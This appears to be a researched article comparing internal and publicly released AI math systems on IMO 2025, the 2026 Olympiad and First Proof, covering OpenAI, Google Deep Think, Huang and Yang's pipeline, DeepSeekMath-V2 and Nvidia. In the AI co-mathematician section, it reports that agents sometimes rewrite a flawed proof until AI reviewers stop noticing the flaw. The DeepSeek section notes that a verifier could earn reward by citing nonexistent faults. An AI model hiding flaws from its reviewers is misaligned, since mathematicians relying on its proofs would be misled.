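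OpenAI said it used "no bespoke test-time harness whatsoever," even though one model selected from the work of two models. This supports the narrower reading of Tworek's July remark, that "no evaluation harness" meant no software built specifically for that contest.

The results are only partly comparable with the Olympiad. The reports describe the second model only as an experimental reasoning model, so it is unclear whether it was the July model. Programmers can also run code on test cases before submitting it, which isn't possible with a natural-language proof. The best public model that outsiders tried on the Olympiad problems in July scored only 13 of 42 points. GPT-5 wasn't among the models they tried, and its 11 programs don't show how well it would have written proofs.

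### The promised release

Altman said a release was "many months" away. Wei's announcement said that OpenAI didn't plan to release anything with this level of mathematical ability "for several months." Both said that GPT-5, which was coming soon, was a different model. When someone asked Tworek whether the breakthrough would be in GPT-5, he replied that it would come in a later model, "probably end of year thing." The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025) took this to mean that a public release was possible by the end of 2025. Brown told Sequoia Capital that the team also wanted to give mathematicians access but was still working out how.

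OpenAI released GPT-5 in August as a separate model. Tworek later said that a "much better version" of the IMO model would arrive in the coming months, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI promises a “much better version” of its Olympic math gold model*. Gary Marcus asked him whether it would replace the GPT-5 series or be a specialist model. Tworek answered that OpenAI had never released a narrowly focused model and that public releases now had to be highly polished.

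GPT-5.2 is the obvious candidate. OpenAI's *Advancing science and math with GPT‑5.2* (December 11, 2025) calls it "our strongest model yet for math and science work." The date fits Tworek's forecast, but any improved model would fit the description, so this doesn't establish a connection to the Olympiad system. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever released that system or a direct descendant of it.

Part of the difficulty is that OpenAI's staff had promised different things. Altman said that the new techniques would go into future models, which could happen without the July model ever being released. Tworek was talking about an improved version of the model itself. Outsiders can't tell whether a finished product uses the techniques or is based on the July model unless OpenAI tells them. They can test whether a public model has reached the promised level by giving it new Olympiad problems and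 grading its proofs. For most customers, that result is more useful than knowing how the model was built.

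## Gemini Deep Think: the gold-medal system and the version sold to subscribers

Google DeepMind announced its Olympiad result on July 21, 2025, two days after OpenAI. An "advanced version" of Gemini Deep Think had solved the same five problems as OpenAI's model and also scored 35 points. Eleven days later, Google began selling a model called Deep Think, and Google itself published that model's much lower score on the same six problems.

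Deep Think is a reasoning mode of Gemini, Google's family of language models. It uses what Google calls parallel thinking, in which the model explores several possible solutions at once and can revise or combine them before giving one answer. Best-of-n selection instead keeps the candidates separate and discards all but one. Both methods take a lot of compute because the model generates far more text than the user sees.

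Luong and Lockhart, who coordinated the Olympiad project, say they gave this version extra reinforcement learning using data on multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. It also had the collection of worked solutions and the Olympiad hints. Google's 2024 systems relied on formal translations of the problems and took two to three days of computation to score 28 points, one short of that year's gold threshold. The 2025 system read the official problem statements and, according to Google, finished within the contestants' time limit.

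### What the official grading covered

The IMO's coordinators marked Google's proofs by the criteria they used for students. Gregor Dolinar, the IMO's president, confirmed the 35 points, exactly the gold threshold, and said that graders had found the solutions clear, precise and mostly easy to follow. The IMO's *Results* lists 72 gold medalists in 2025, of whom 26 scored higher than 35 and 46 tied with the two AI systems. Three of the six British contestants matched the systems' marks on every problem, with full marks on the first five and zero on the last, according to the British Mathematical Olympiad's *IMO 2025 results* (2025).

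Deep Think worked on the IMO problems without the exam-hall supervision that students have. Before a coordinator marks a student's paper, that supervision has already established who wrote it, how long it took and that the student had only one try. Axios' *Google and OpenAI are vying for top AI mathlete* (2025) reported that only Google had "officially entered the competition," which suggests more supervision than there was. The IMO said, in an AFP report carried by the Himalaya Times (2025), that technology companies had "privately tested closed-source AI models" on the problems.

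Google's score is about as reliable as a student's, but we have only Google's word for how the system earned it. Luong and Lockhart don't say how many approaches the system explored, whether the five proofs came from a single run, or what the run cost.

### The version subscribers got

On August 1, 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Deep Think to subscribers of AI Ultra, its most expensive individual plan, which cost $249.99 a month according to VentureBeat. Subscribers could send it a fixed number of prompts a day. Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* called the model a "variation" of the one that had won gold. It was faster than the gold-medal version, which took hours on hard problems, and it reached bronze level on the 2025 Olympiad in Google's internal evaluations.

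Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025), published the same day, gives the score as 60.7%, or about 25.5 out of 42 points. The 2025 thresholds were 35 for gold, 28 for silver and 19 for bronze, so the released version scored in the bronze range, about 9.5 points (more than one full 7-point problem) below the gold-medal system.

Olympiad marks are whole numbers, so the score of 25.5 points must be an average. According to the model card, Google averaged several trials on its smaller benchmarks and counted every attempt. The gold-medal system's 35 points, however, come from the one occasion Google reported. If that system would have averaged less over many attempts, the real difference between the two models is smaller than 9.5 points.

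The lower score also came from Google's own tests, and no Olympiad coordinator is known to have checked the marks. An outside check matters more for this score than for five complete proofs, because an average of 25.5 almost certainly includes partial credit. But Google has little reason to understate how good its new product is, so any bias in the 60.7% is probably upward, which would make the real gap larger.

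Google says the gap exists because the released version spends less time thinking, and its own documents fit that explanation fairly well. The model card describes the extra reinforcement learning and the collection of worked solutions in almost the same words that Luong and Lockhart had used for the gold-medal system, so the special training doesn't seem to explain the gap. *Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) shows that the gold-medal version's scores on a set of Olympiad-level proof problems rose steadily with the computation it used. Cutting the thinking time should therefore lower the score even if nothing else changes. Google may also have changed other things, and the model card doesn't mention the Olympiad hints.

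The version sold to subscribers was still much better at these problems than Google's standard model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had scored about 13 points even when its testers picked the best of 32 answers.

Google also gave the gold-medal version to a small group of mathematicians and academics, while OpenAI's team was still working out how to give mathematicians access to its model. People outside Google could now choose the problems. But Google said it would use their feedback to improve the product, and private feedback to a developer is no substitute for a published test that counts failures.

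### Epoch AI's tests of the released version

The most thorough outside test of the subscriber version is Epoch AI's *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. Google commissioned and paid for it, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. Epoch AI warned that it had not tested the model that won gold.

Google offered no way to query the model automatically, so four Epoch AI employees entered all 350 FrontierMath problems by hand in the Gemini app over several days. They sent each problem in a single message and took a screenshot every time to show that Deep Think mode was on. A colleague checked the screenshots. When the model returned nothing, they tried again, up to ten times, but it never responded to nine of the problems. The testers also gave credit for correct answers in the wrong format, which raised the score on the main problem set by about three percentage points.

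Deep Think scored 29% on that main set and 10% on Tier 4, the hardest problems. Both scores were records at the time on the first version of the benchmark. They aren't strictly comparable with those of models Epoch AI ran in its usual harness, because the app has its own tools for running code and searching the web.

Epoch AI credits the records to wide knowledge and careful calculation more than to originality. Deep Think solved five Tier 4 problems, including one that no other developer's models had solved. Jonathan Novak, who wrote that problem, said that it belongs to a large class of problems that can all be solved with essentially the same argument, and that the model had followed the approach he had in mind.

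The model did much worse when it had to prove something unfamiliar. Epoch AI gave it two of the harder problems from the 2024 Olympiad, ten times each, and it never solved either. In the first, a snail has to cross a grid of 2,024 rows. Every row except the first and last hides one monster, no two monsters share a column, and the snail goes back to the start whenever it meets one. The task is to find the fewest attempts that guarantee a crossing, which is three. Deep Think gave the correct number in four of its ten tries, but its reasoning was completely wrong every time. A benchmark that checks only final answers would have marked those four tries correct.

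AlphaProof, Google's 2024 system, had solved the second problem. According to a Google representative, AlphaProof had also generated training data for Deep Think. Deep Think got the final answer wrong in nine of ten tries. In the tenth, it found the right value but assumed the step it needed to prove.

Both problems had been public for months before the model's training data ended in January 2025, so a correct proof might only have been evidence of memorization. Failure is easier to interpret, but it isn't definite evidence about the gold-medal version, which might have solved either problem if given hours.

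Two mathematicians also tried the model on their own work. Paata Ivanisvili gave it eight research problems, and on six of them it cited papers that didn't exist or didn't contain the results it attributed to them. It once reported a counterexample to a conjecture and credited it to two of his collaborators. He found GPT-5 Pro much more reliable on references, but he thought Deep Think was good at identifying the real difficulty in an argument. Dan Romik got better citations from it, including one to a recent paper he hadn't known about. Deep Think also found a logical error in the commentary on a proof in his graduate textbook, but it failed to solve a problem that o3-mini, an older and smaller model, had once solved for him.

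It could also get easy questions wrong. When asked how many trucks that can each carry 2,000 pounds are needed to carry 80 flagstones of 75 pounds each, it answered three. The total weight is exactly three truckloads, but each truck can carry only 26 whole stones, so the job takes four trucks.

One of Epoch AI's observations supports Google's account that the released version is a faster variation of the gold-medal version. Most models solve geometry problems by turning them into coordinates and working through the algebra. The released version did this less than other models, as had the gold-medal version at the Olympiad. This similarity doesn't show how much of the gold-medal version's ability the released version kept.

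### One name for several systems

When the product launched, Logan Kilpatrick, a Google product lead, conflated the two versions, posting that the model "that won the IMO Gold Medal" was now available to Ultra subscribers. Willison recorded the post and the "quick correction" that followed, in which Kilpatrick explained that subscribers were getting a faster variation and that the full model was going to mathematicians.

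Much of the press coverage mentioned both versions but put the more exciting one first. Beebom's headline was *You Can Now Use Gemini 2.5 Deep Think AI That Can Win a Math Olympiad*, while the article explained that the Olympiad version was a different one and that the public version reached bronze. VentureBeat told readers plainly that they were getting a "bronze" model, but ended by telling businesses that they could now use "a Math Olympiad medal-winning model," which is defensible only if bronze counts. TechRepublic's *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Is Google's Most Advanced AI Model to Date* kept the versions separate throughout.

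These mistakes were easy to make because, by autumn 2025, Google had used the name Deep Think for at least three systems. It called the gold-medal system the "official version" of Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and sold a different one to subscribers as Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. In September 2025, Breuer announced for Google that another "advanced version" had reached gold-medal level at the ICPC and solved a problem that no human team had solved. Luong and Mirrokni later described the ICPC entrant as an updated version of the Olympiad system. Of the systems called Deep Think that autumn, subscribers could use only the one that was weakest at mathematics.

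Google nevertheless deserves credit for what it disclosed. Its August 2025 launch post said that the product was a different version, that it was weaker on the Olympiad and that the bronze rating was Google's own, so anyone who read past the headline probably understood what Google was selling. The model card gave a figure that readers could compare with the gold-medal system's 35 points. With o3, by contrast, buyers learned how far the released model fell short of the preview because ARC Prize tested it.

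### Gold level in a released version

Google says that by February 2026 at the latest, subscribers had a version of Deep Think that could reach gold level on the 2025 problems. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* announced a major upgrade, available that day to Ultra subscribers and, through an early access program, to selected researchers and businesses. 9to5Google (2026) covered the release on February 12, a little under seven months after the gold-medal announcement.

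Google again did the measurement itself. Google DeepMind's *Model Evaluation* (2026) explains that the company ran the new model on all six problems four times and averaged the results, and that independent experts graded the answers against the standard solutions. An average of four runs is better evidence of reliability than the single success reported in July 2025. But the problems and their solutions had been public since that month, so a model finished in early 2026 might have learned the answers in training. Google DeepMind's account of its method doesn't mention any check for this. The older Deep Think models could not have learned the answers that way, because Google collected their training data before the contest.

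| Deep Think version | Who could use it | Result on the 2025 problems | Who tested and graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal version, July 2025 | A small group of mathematicians, from August | 35 points | Google ran it, IMO coordinators graded it |
| Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, August 2025 | Ultra subscribers | About 25.5 points on average | Google's internal evaluation |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think, February 2026 | Ultra subscribers and selected outside users | Gold level | Google ran it four times, independent experts graded it |

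Luong and Mirrokni compare the gold-medal version of Deep Think with a version from January 2026 without relying on the 2025 problems. On IMO-ProofBench Advanced, the set of Olympiad-level proof problems, the January version scored higher at every level of computation they plotted, reaching about 90% at the highest level. Human experts graded all the proofs. Luong had helped create the benchmark, so Google was still evaluating its own progress, and "the latest advanced version" in January wasn't necessarily the one that subscribers got in February. By then Google was also using Deep Think inside Aletheia, a research agent that checks and revises its own proofs.

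If the February claim is right, the release gap on this test lasted about half a year. Google had a better model by then, so subscribers didn't have to wait for the original system to become cheap enough to sell.

### The AI co-mathematician

A harness can produce a gap as large as the one between the two Deep Think versions, even when the underlying model is already public. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system that runs on standard Gemini models without special training. The system solved 23 of the 48 problems that counted on FrontierMath Tier 4 (48%), a record when the paper appeared in May 2026. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the publicly available model it is based on, had solved about nine on its own (19%).

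In the AI co-mathematician, a coordinating agent sets goals with the user and splits the work into parallel streams, each with its own coordinator. Those coordinators can assign other agents to search the literature, write and run programs, or attempt a proof. Each stream ends in a written report, which several AI reviewers must all approve before the stream counts as finished. For the FrontierMath test, the developers removed the conversation with the user, gave the system the single goal of solving the problem, and required an answer within 48 hours.

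Epoch AI entered the problems and collected the answers itself, using a system that the public couldn't use. The developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them, and Epoch AI recorded the failures as well as the successes. For the Olympiad in July 2025, by contrast, Google ran the system and outsiders graded the answers.

However, not all 29 percentage points can be credited to better organization. Zheng and colleagues ran the system without Epoch AI's usual token limit, so it probably cost more to run than anything Epoch AI had tested before. The system could also hand work to Deep Think, a stronger reasoner than Gemini 3.1 Pro. Access to Deep Think can't be the whole explanation, because the AI co-mathematician also clearly beat a single call to Deep Think on 100 of Google's own research-level problems. But a single call uses much less computation, and the published comparisons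 don't separate the effect of extra computation from that of the system's design.

Some of the examples suggest that the design matters. One problem about geometric tilings becomes manageable when translated into a huge logic puzzle that a standard program can solve. The AI co-mathematician could write, test and fix the code this required. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Deep Think, each working alone, tried to solve the problem by pure theory, which was much harder. On another problem, the AI co-mathematician looked up the exact statement of a theorem, while the models working alone tried to use more general results that didn't quite fit.

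The same machinery can also make mistakes harder to find. Zheng and colleagues report that when an agent can't repair a flawed argument, it sometimes keeps rewriting until the AI reviewers no longer notice the flaw. They say this is fairly rare. A flaw hidden this way wouldn't show up on FrontierMath if the final answer was right, but it matters to a mathematician who wants a proof.

In everyday use a person also steers the system, so it becomes difficult to say whose result it is. Marc Lackenby, one of the first mathematicians to try it, asked about an open problem in group theory. The system wrote a proof, and one of its own reviewers found a gap. Lackenby thought the strategy was very clever, realized he knew how to fill the gap, and told the system how. The system then wrote up a complete proof, so it would be only about half right to say that AI solved the problem.

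Google at first gave the AI co-mathematician to only a small number of mathematicians, but an outsider with enough money and programming skill could try to build something like it around the Gemini models that Google already sells. In July 2025, by contrast, nobody outside Google could have rebuilt the gold-medal Deep Think, because the model itself was private.

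## Public models on the same six Olympiad problems

Nobody outside Google and OpenAI could run the systems that scored 35 of 42 points in July 2025. But after the contest, anyone could give the same six problems to a model already on sale. Several groups did, and their results help show how far ahead the two companies were. The size of that lead depends heavily on the harness around the public model.

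### MathArena's test

MathArena, a project of ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT, gives language models the problems from mathematics competitions as soon as they come out, before developers can train on the solutions. Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) describe in *MathArena* how the project tested public models on the Olympiad. For each problem, a model wrote 32 proofs and then compared them in pairs in a knockout tournament, and MathArena graded only the winner. Each model took the six-problem exam four times, so its score is based on 24 proofs selected from 768.

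The Olympiad's marking schemes are internal, so MathArena's graders wrote their own, with points for partial progress. Two of them marked each proof independently, without knowing which model had written it. They followed the procedure of an earlier test on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). According to *Proof or Bluff* (2025), that test had four graders, each of whom had been on a national IMO team or reached the final stage of selection for one.

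Of the five models that MathArena tested in July, Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, averaging 13.3 points. That is just under 32% of the available points and well short of the 19 needed for bronze. It averaged five points out of seven on the third problem and none on the second and sixth. OpenAI's o3 scored 7 points and xAI's Grok 4 scored 5. One pass through the exam cost about $108 with Gemini and $132 with Grok. GPT-5, released in August, later scored 16 points, still below bronze, at a cost of about $54.

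Even these scores depended heavily on selecting drafts through a tournament. One grader looked through some of the rejected drafts, found many very weak, and estimated that the models would have scored below 10% without this selection. The tournament was imperfect, however, as the same grader thought some rejected drafts were more coherent than the winners, though they contained more factual errors.

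Epoch AI was more impressed with the public models than the medal thresholds would suggest. It pointed out that Gemini 2.5 Pro fully solved one of the harder problems in the best of its four runs. Epoch AI had argued since the spring that public models already had much of what they needed for such problems, and it saw Deep Think's gold as fulfilling that potential. If that was right, a better harness should have gotten much better results from the same public model.

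### Huang and Yang's pipeline

Within days of the contest, Huang and Yang (2025) claimed to have built such a harness. Their paper, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Capable of Winning Gold at IMO 2025*, reports that the model, which had just scored 13 points for MathArena, solved the first five problems correctly without further training.

Their diagnosis was that the model ran out of room. Gemini 2.5 Pro could spend at most 32,768 tokens on thinking before it answered, and even a trivial fact could take it a few thousand tokens to prove. On Olympiad problems it almost always used up the whole allowance. Drawing 32 separate drafts doesn't help with this, because each one starts from nothing and hits the same limit. Huang and Yang instead let the model continue from its own earlier work, in six steps:

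1. The model writes several first attempts. The instructions put rigor ahead of getting the answer, and tell it to present partial results if it can't find a complete proof.
2. It reviews and improves each attempt, with a fresh allowance of thinking tokens.
3. In the role of a grader, it goes through the proof line by line and lists the faults. A fault is either a critical error, which breaks the logic, or a justification gap, where the conclusion may be right but the argument is incomplete.
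4. It reviews the list, since some of the complaints may be mistaken.
5. It revises the proof in light of the list and returns to step 3.
6. The pipeline accepts a proof that passes the check five times, and rejects one that still has critical errors or major gaps after many rounds.

A first attempt therefore only has to be close enough to a correct proof for the later rounds to repair it. Huang and Yang note that MathArena's method gave a rigorous proof of the third problem about half the time. For 32 independent drafts to include a correct one that often, each draft needs only about a 2% chance of being correct, since $1 - 0.98^{32} \approx 0.48$. The true rate must have been higher if the model sometimes picked an incorrect draft when a correct one was available. Huang and Yang got their own proof of the problem from 20 first attempts.

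The first version of Huang and Yang's paper had an obvious weakness because they had added the sentence "Let us try to solve the problem by induction" after the first problem and a similar sentence recommending analytic geometry after the second. They conceded that these were hints but argued that the hints mainly saved computation, since induction and analytic geometry are standard methods and a system with many agents would assign an agent to try each.

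That is reasonable, but somebody still had to pick the right method, and a person who picks it after the solutions are out may know that it works. Huang and Yang gave a better answer in a later version of the paper, where they removed the two sentences, changed nothing else in their code, and still got both proofs, using more computation. By October 2025 they had also obtained five solutions without hints from each of Grok 4 and GPT-5.

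The pipeline's reliability is less clear. Huang and Yang's main evidence is the proofs, which they print in full, so readers can check them as they could OpenAI's. But they specify the number of first attempts only for the third problem, where it was 20, and otherwise say "some number of times." They also give their accuracy as about 85.7%, or 36 points. Five complete solutions earn 35, so they may have counted a point for partial work on the sixth problem. None of the three models solved that problem, and Gemini's attempt relied on a false claim about how tiles can lie on a grid.

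Two later tests are more informative because other people ran the pipeline. MathArena ran Huang and Yang's public code with Gemini 2.5 Pro on the 2025 International Mathematics Competition for University Students, which took place after the code was released. The pipeline scored 94.5%, which would have placed it third among 434 contestants. Gemini on its own scored 57.7%, enough for 92nd place. This is the best evidence that the pipeline greatly improves the model's performance.

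Huang and Yang's pipeline did worse in the other test. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (2026) compares several pipelines on IMO-ProofBench Advanced, the Olympiad-level proof problems that Google had used to evaluate Deep Think. With the same base model, a new pipeline got more than twice the expert-graded score of Huang and Yang's, on roughly a tenth of the budget. Huang and Yang's score must therefore have been below 50%, compared with 83% for solving five of the six Olympiad problems. The comparison comes from the developers of the competing pipeline, and some of the problems are at the hardest Olympiad level. Still, it suggests that a user who ran Huang and Yang's code once on a new Olympiad shouldn't have counted on five solutions.

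### DeepSeekMath-V2

In November 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that it said could do the same. The model is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and, with enough hardware, run it. Unlike Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was trained specifically to write and check proofs.

OpenAI's team claimed to have found a way to reward a model for proofs that no program can mark, but didn't explain it. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) describe one in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. They had mathematicians score a sample of machine-written proofs as 1 (complete), 0.5 (minor errors) or 0 (fatally flawed), then trained a verifier to predict those scores and explain any faults. The verifier could get full reward by giving a bad proof the right score while citing faults that didn't exist, so they trained a second model to check whether the faults were real. They then used the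 verifier's scores to train the model that writes the proofs. As that model improved, it produced proofs that were harder to judge, which they used to train the verifier further.

For the hardest problems, Shao and colleagues also used a great deal of test-time compute. The model wrote 64 proofs of each problem and checked each proof 64 times, for a total of 4,096 checks before the first revision. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the critiques, and wrote a revised proof for every pair. It repeated this until a proof passed all 64 checks, or for up to 16 rounds, which would produce more than 8,000 revised proofs of a single problem.

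DeepSeekMath-V2 solved the first five Olympiad problems but not the sixth. Shao and colleagues say that "mathematical experts" assessed the proofs, but DeepSeek seems to have engaged these experts itself, which would make the grading less independent than Google's. The model may also have seen the solutions in training. They had been online for four months, and the training problems came from Art of Problem Solving, a website with a large archive of Olympiad problems. According to its description, which gives no end date, the training collection favored problems from after 2010. However, outsiders can run this model on newer problems, which they could not do with the systems from July.

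### When the public caught up

| System | Who could run it | Result on the 2025 problems | Grading | Months after July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, best of 32 | Anyone | 13.3 points | MathArena's human graders | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro in Huang and Yang's pipeline, two hints | Anyone | 5 of 6 solved | Claimed by Huang and Yang, proofs public | 0 |
| GPT-5, best of 32 | Anyone | 16 points | MathArena's human graders | 1 or more |
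| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and GPT-5 in the pipeline, no hints | Anyone | 5 of 6 solved by each | Claimed by Huang and Yang, proofs public | 3 |
| DeepSeekMath-V2 | Anyone with the hardware | 5 of 6 solved | Experts, apparently DeepSeek's own | 4 |
| Gemini 3 Deep Think | Google's Ultra subscribers | Gold level | Independent experts, on Google's runs | 7 |

The table has no gold-level score from a test in which outsiders ran a public general-purpose model on the 2025 problems and people graded the proofs, and no such result seems to exist. The closest is on the leaderboard site LLM Stats, where a page titled *IMO 2025* (unrelated to the Olympiad grader's essay of the same name) lists 35 points for MiniMax M3, a model from the Chinese company MiniMax. Two other models did the grading, and it is unclear who ran the test.

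The row is probably missing mainly because the 2025 problems became outdated as a test before ordinary models became good enough. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a later MathArena paper, explains that the project retires tests that models have saturated or may have seen in training. By May 2026 it had stopped maintaining its 2025 Olympiad test and moved on to the 2026 USAMO, which was held that March and also has six proof problems. GPT-5.5, a general OpenAI model that MathArena could run itself, scored 98%. A jury of language models graded the solutions first, and people then reviewed every one. So ten months after the July announcements, an outside group had found a general model close to perfect on a new national Olympiad. This result doesn't show exactly when such a model could first have won gold at the international one.

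### Why old problems lose their value

Once solutions are online, models can learn them in training. MathArena (Balunovic et al.) measured how much this can inflate scores on the AIME, an American contest in which every answer is a whole number. It compared models' scores on the 2024 and 2025 contests, using human contestants' results to correct for differences in difficulty. Many models scored 10 to 20 percentage points higher than expected on the 2024 problems, and one scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller for a less prominent contest, which developers were less likely to have included in their training data.

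A model with web search can look up solutions that weren't in its training data. Huang and Yang didn't use Deep Think, GPT-5 Pro or xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, partly because users couldn't turn off web search in those products.

Developers can also adapt a system to old problems without training on the solutions. They try several versions of a model or harness and keep the one that does best on recent Olympiads. This is normal engineering, but it makes the score on those Olympiads a poor predictor of the score on the next one. The 2025 problems are now used this way. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) discloses that Nvidia, the chip company, included them in the set of 133 problems it used to track the progress of one of its mathematical models. Nvidia then entered the resulting system in the 2026 Olympiad, which was a better test because the problems were new.

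### What the later successes show

Huang and Yang's result makes the July announcements more believable because it shows that models of the time could score 35 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro was already on sale before the contest, so it can't have learned the solutions. The result also gives people less reason to suspect that Google or OpenAI must have cheated to get five correct proofs.

It also makes the announcements less impressive. If Huang and Yang's five proofs would earn full marks, a harness raised the same public model's score from 13 points to 35. Some of that gain may have come from repeated attempts that a single run wouldn't reproduce. But a company could have reached the same score in July with a model no better than the one it was selling, so the score alone didn't prove that it had a stronger unreleased model. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* supports this, since its best run used a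 public Gemini model and beat the gold-medal version of Deep Think on IMO-ProofBench Advanced.

These results don't reveal how the internal systems worked, because different methods led to the same score of 35. Huang and Yang used an ordinary model and a loop of criticism and revision. DeepSeek trained a specialist model to criticize its own proofs, and Google described a model that explores several ideas in parallel. All of them solved the same five problems and failed on the sixth. OpenAI may have used any of these methods or something else. DeepSeek's paper does show that two abilities the OpenAI team claimed were feasible, since DeepSeekMath-V2 learned from proofs that no program could mark and could usually identify the real faults in a proof it had failed to complete. The paper doesn't show that OpenAI did either of these things in the same way, or that the July model did them equally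 well.

### The 2026 Olympiad

The 2026 Olympiad, held in Shanghai in July, gave everyone six new problems. Nvidia entered a system made up of three versions of its Nemotron 3 Ultra model, one for general use and two with extra training on proofs. Official IMO graders marked every proof and gave the system 30 points, one above the gold threshold. Nvidia has released the models, most of the training data, the code and the submitted proofs, so outsiders can run the system on their own problems.

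Moshkov and colleagues also disclose their procedure and computing use, which the two companies kept private in 2025. The system wrote 384 proofs of each problem in the first round. If none passed all 16 checks, it revised the best ones for up to eight rounds. It then used a separate panel of 48 machine judgments to choose which proof to submit. The run used about 2.3 billion tokens, or nearly 400 million per problem, and 4,800 hours of Nvidia GB200 chip time. Although the models are public, an ordinary chatbot user gets far less computation than this.

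Nvidia's report also contains a warning about letting models grade proofs. The system's own checks during the contest put its total at about 32 points, as did a separate jury of models that graded the proofs afterwards, but the official graders gave it 30. The whole difference came from the third and sixth problems, where both sets of model graders gave too much credit to proofs that officially earned one point each.

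Two Chinese companies reported better results with much less detail. Huawei said its Celia system scored a perfect 42, and Xiaohongshu, the social media company known in English as RedNote, said the same of its model dots-note-3.0. Only seven of the 666 students scored 42. Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports Xiaohongshu as saying that the competition's organizers arranged the grading and that the rules banned all human intervention, including hints, edits and choosing among several solutions. Those are the right things to ban, but only Xiaohongshu vouches that the rules were followed. Neither company has published enough about its compute or number of attempts for outsiders to compare the systems.

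Deedy Das, a partner at the venture capital firm Menlo Ventures, gave the 2026 problems to four models, from OpenAI, Anthropic, the startup Axiom Math and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, and reported a perfect 42 points for each. According to Jurnalul's *Premieră mondială* (2026), the IMO's official process covered Huawei's and Xiaohongshu's proofs, while agents based on Anthropic's Claude graded the proofs in Das's test. Much of the press treated all six scores as equivalent. Das's result may well be right, since GPT-5.5 had come close to a perfect score on the USAMO, but after Nvidia's experience someone should grade the proofs by hand before counting them as perfect.

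## First Proof: internal and public systems on the same unpublished problems

Even a perfect Olympiad score doesn't show how well a system would do at research. In February 2026, eleven mathematicians set out to test this with ten problems from their own work, in a project called First Proof. They had solved the problems but hadn't published the solutions. OpenAI and Google tried the problems on systems that outsiders couldn't run, and these systems solved far more of them than the publicly available models that other people tried in the same week.

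### Ten problems and one week

Most of the problems were lemmas, minor theorems proved on the way to a larger one. Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published the problems in *First Proof* on February 5 and posted encrypted proofs online, then unlocked them just before midnight Pacific time on February 13. The organizers kept each human proof to about five pages or less because of the technical limitations of public AI systems at the time.

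Problem 6, set by Daniel Spielman of Yale University, is one of the easier ones to state. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges. Give every point $u$ a number $x_u$, and for each edge take the squared difference between the numbers at its two ends. A set $S$ of points is "ε-light" if, whatever the numbers are, the edges that lie entirely inside $S$ account for at most a fraction $\epsilon$ of the total:

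$$\sum_{uv \text{ inside } S} (x_u - x_v)^2 \;\leq\; \epsilon \sum_{\text{all } uv} (x_u - x_v)^2$$

The problem asks whether there is a constant $c > 0$ such that, for every $\epsilon$ between 0 and 1, every graph has an ε-light set containing at least a fraction $c\epsilon$ of its points. When the organizers gave the problem to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro, the reply was that it couldn't answer, and it showed only that $c$ could be no larger than 1/2. Gemini produced a purported proof, but the ending was vague and Spielman doubted that anyone could repair it.

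The rules required the AI to work on its own. It could search the web, but people could not give it mathematical ideas or help it find the core of a problem. The organizers also asked participants to share complete transcripts, but they enforced neither the rules nor this request. They said the ten problems were not yet a benchmark, and they did not grade the submissions. Mathematicians argued about the proofs on a public message board instead.

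Just before publishing the problems, the organizers gave them to ChatGPT 5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think, using two prompts and no follow-up questions. The models gave correct proofs only for problems 9 and 10, and both were close to published work. Problem 9 was a variant of a theorem that its author, Joe Kileel, had published in 2024. The answer to problem 10 was more efficient than the one by the problem's author, Tamara Kolda, but she found the answer's main idea in an existing paper. Over the next week, amateurs and professional mathematicians built harnesses around public models. According to Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, these efforts together solved only one more problem.

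OpenAI's internal model produced about five proofs that seemed correct, and Google's research agent Aletheia produced about six. The table shows which problems these proofs addressed, based on OpenAI's revised list and the judgments of the experts Google consulted.

| Problem | Public models in the organizers' tests | OpenAI's internal model | Google's Aletheia |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | Not on its list | No answer |
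| 2 | No | Claimed, then withdrawn | Yes |
| 3 | No | Not on its list | No answer |
| 4 | No | Probably | No answer |
| 5 | No | Probably | Yes |
| 6 | No | Probably | No answer |
| 7 | No | Not on its list | Yes |
| 8 | No | Not on its list | Yes, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Yes | Probably | Yes |
| 10 | Yes | Probably | Yes |

The two companies had only three problems in common, so together they may have solved eight.

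### OpenAI's week

OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) explains how the company got its results. OpenAI was training a new model to reason more rigorously and for many hours at a time. James Lee, one of its researchers, tried the problems on this model over a weekend, and it solved problems 9 and 10, the same two that the public models had solved. As training continued, staff kept giving the problems to newer versions, which eventually solved problem 6 and, two days later, problem 4.

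OpenAI's staff helped the model. They sometimes suggested that a newer version retry a strategy that had looked fruitful in an earlier attempt. After getting comments from experts, they asked the model to expand or clarify parts of some proofs. They also passed material back and forth between the model and ChatGPT, which they used for checking, formatting and style. For some problems, they chose the best of a few attempts themselves.

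Some of this help hardly matters. Formatting adds no mathematics, and a request for clarification mostly shows the model where its argument looks weak. Suggesting a strategy is more serious, even if the strategy first came from the model, because knowing which approach to persist with can be a large part of solving a research problem. The Stack's *OpenAI teases a new model capable of real mathematics research* described OpenAI's prompting as rule-breaking. OpenAI conceded that its process was less clean than a properly controlled evaluation. According to The Sociable, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the methodology "leaves a lot to be desired."

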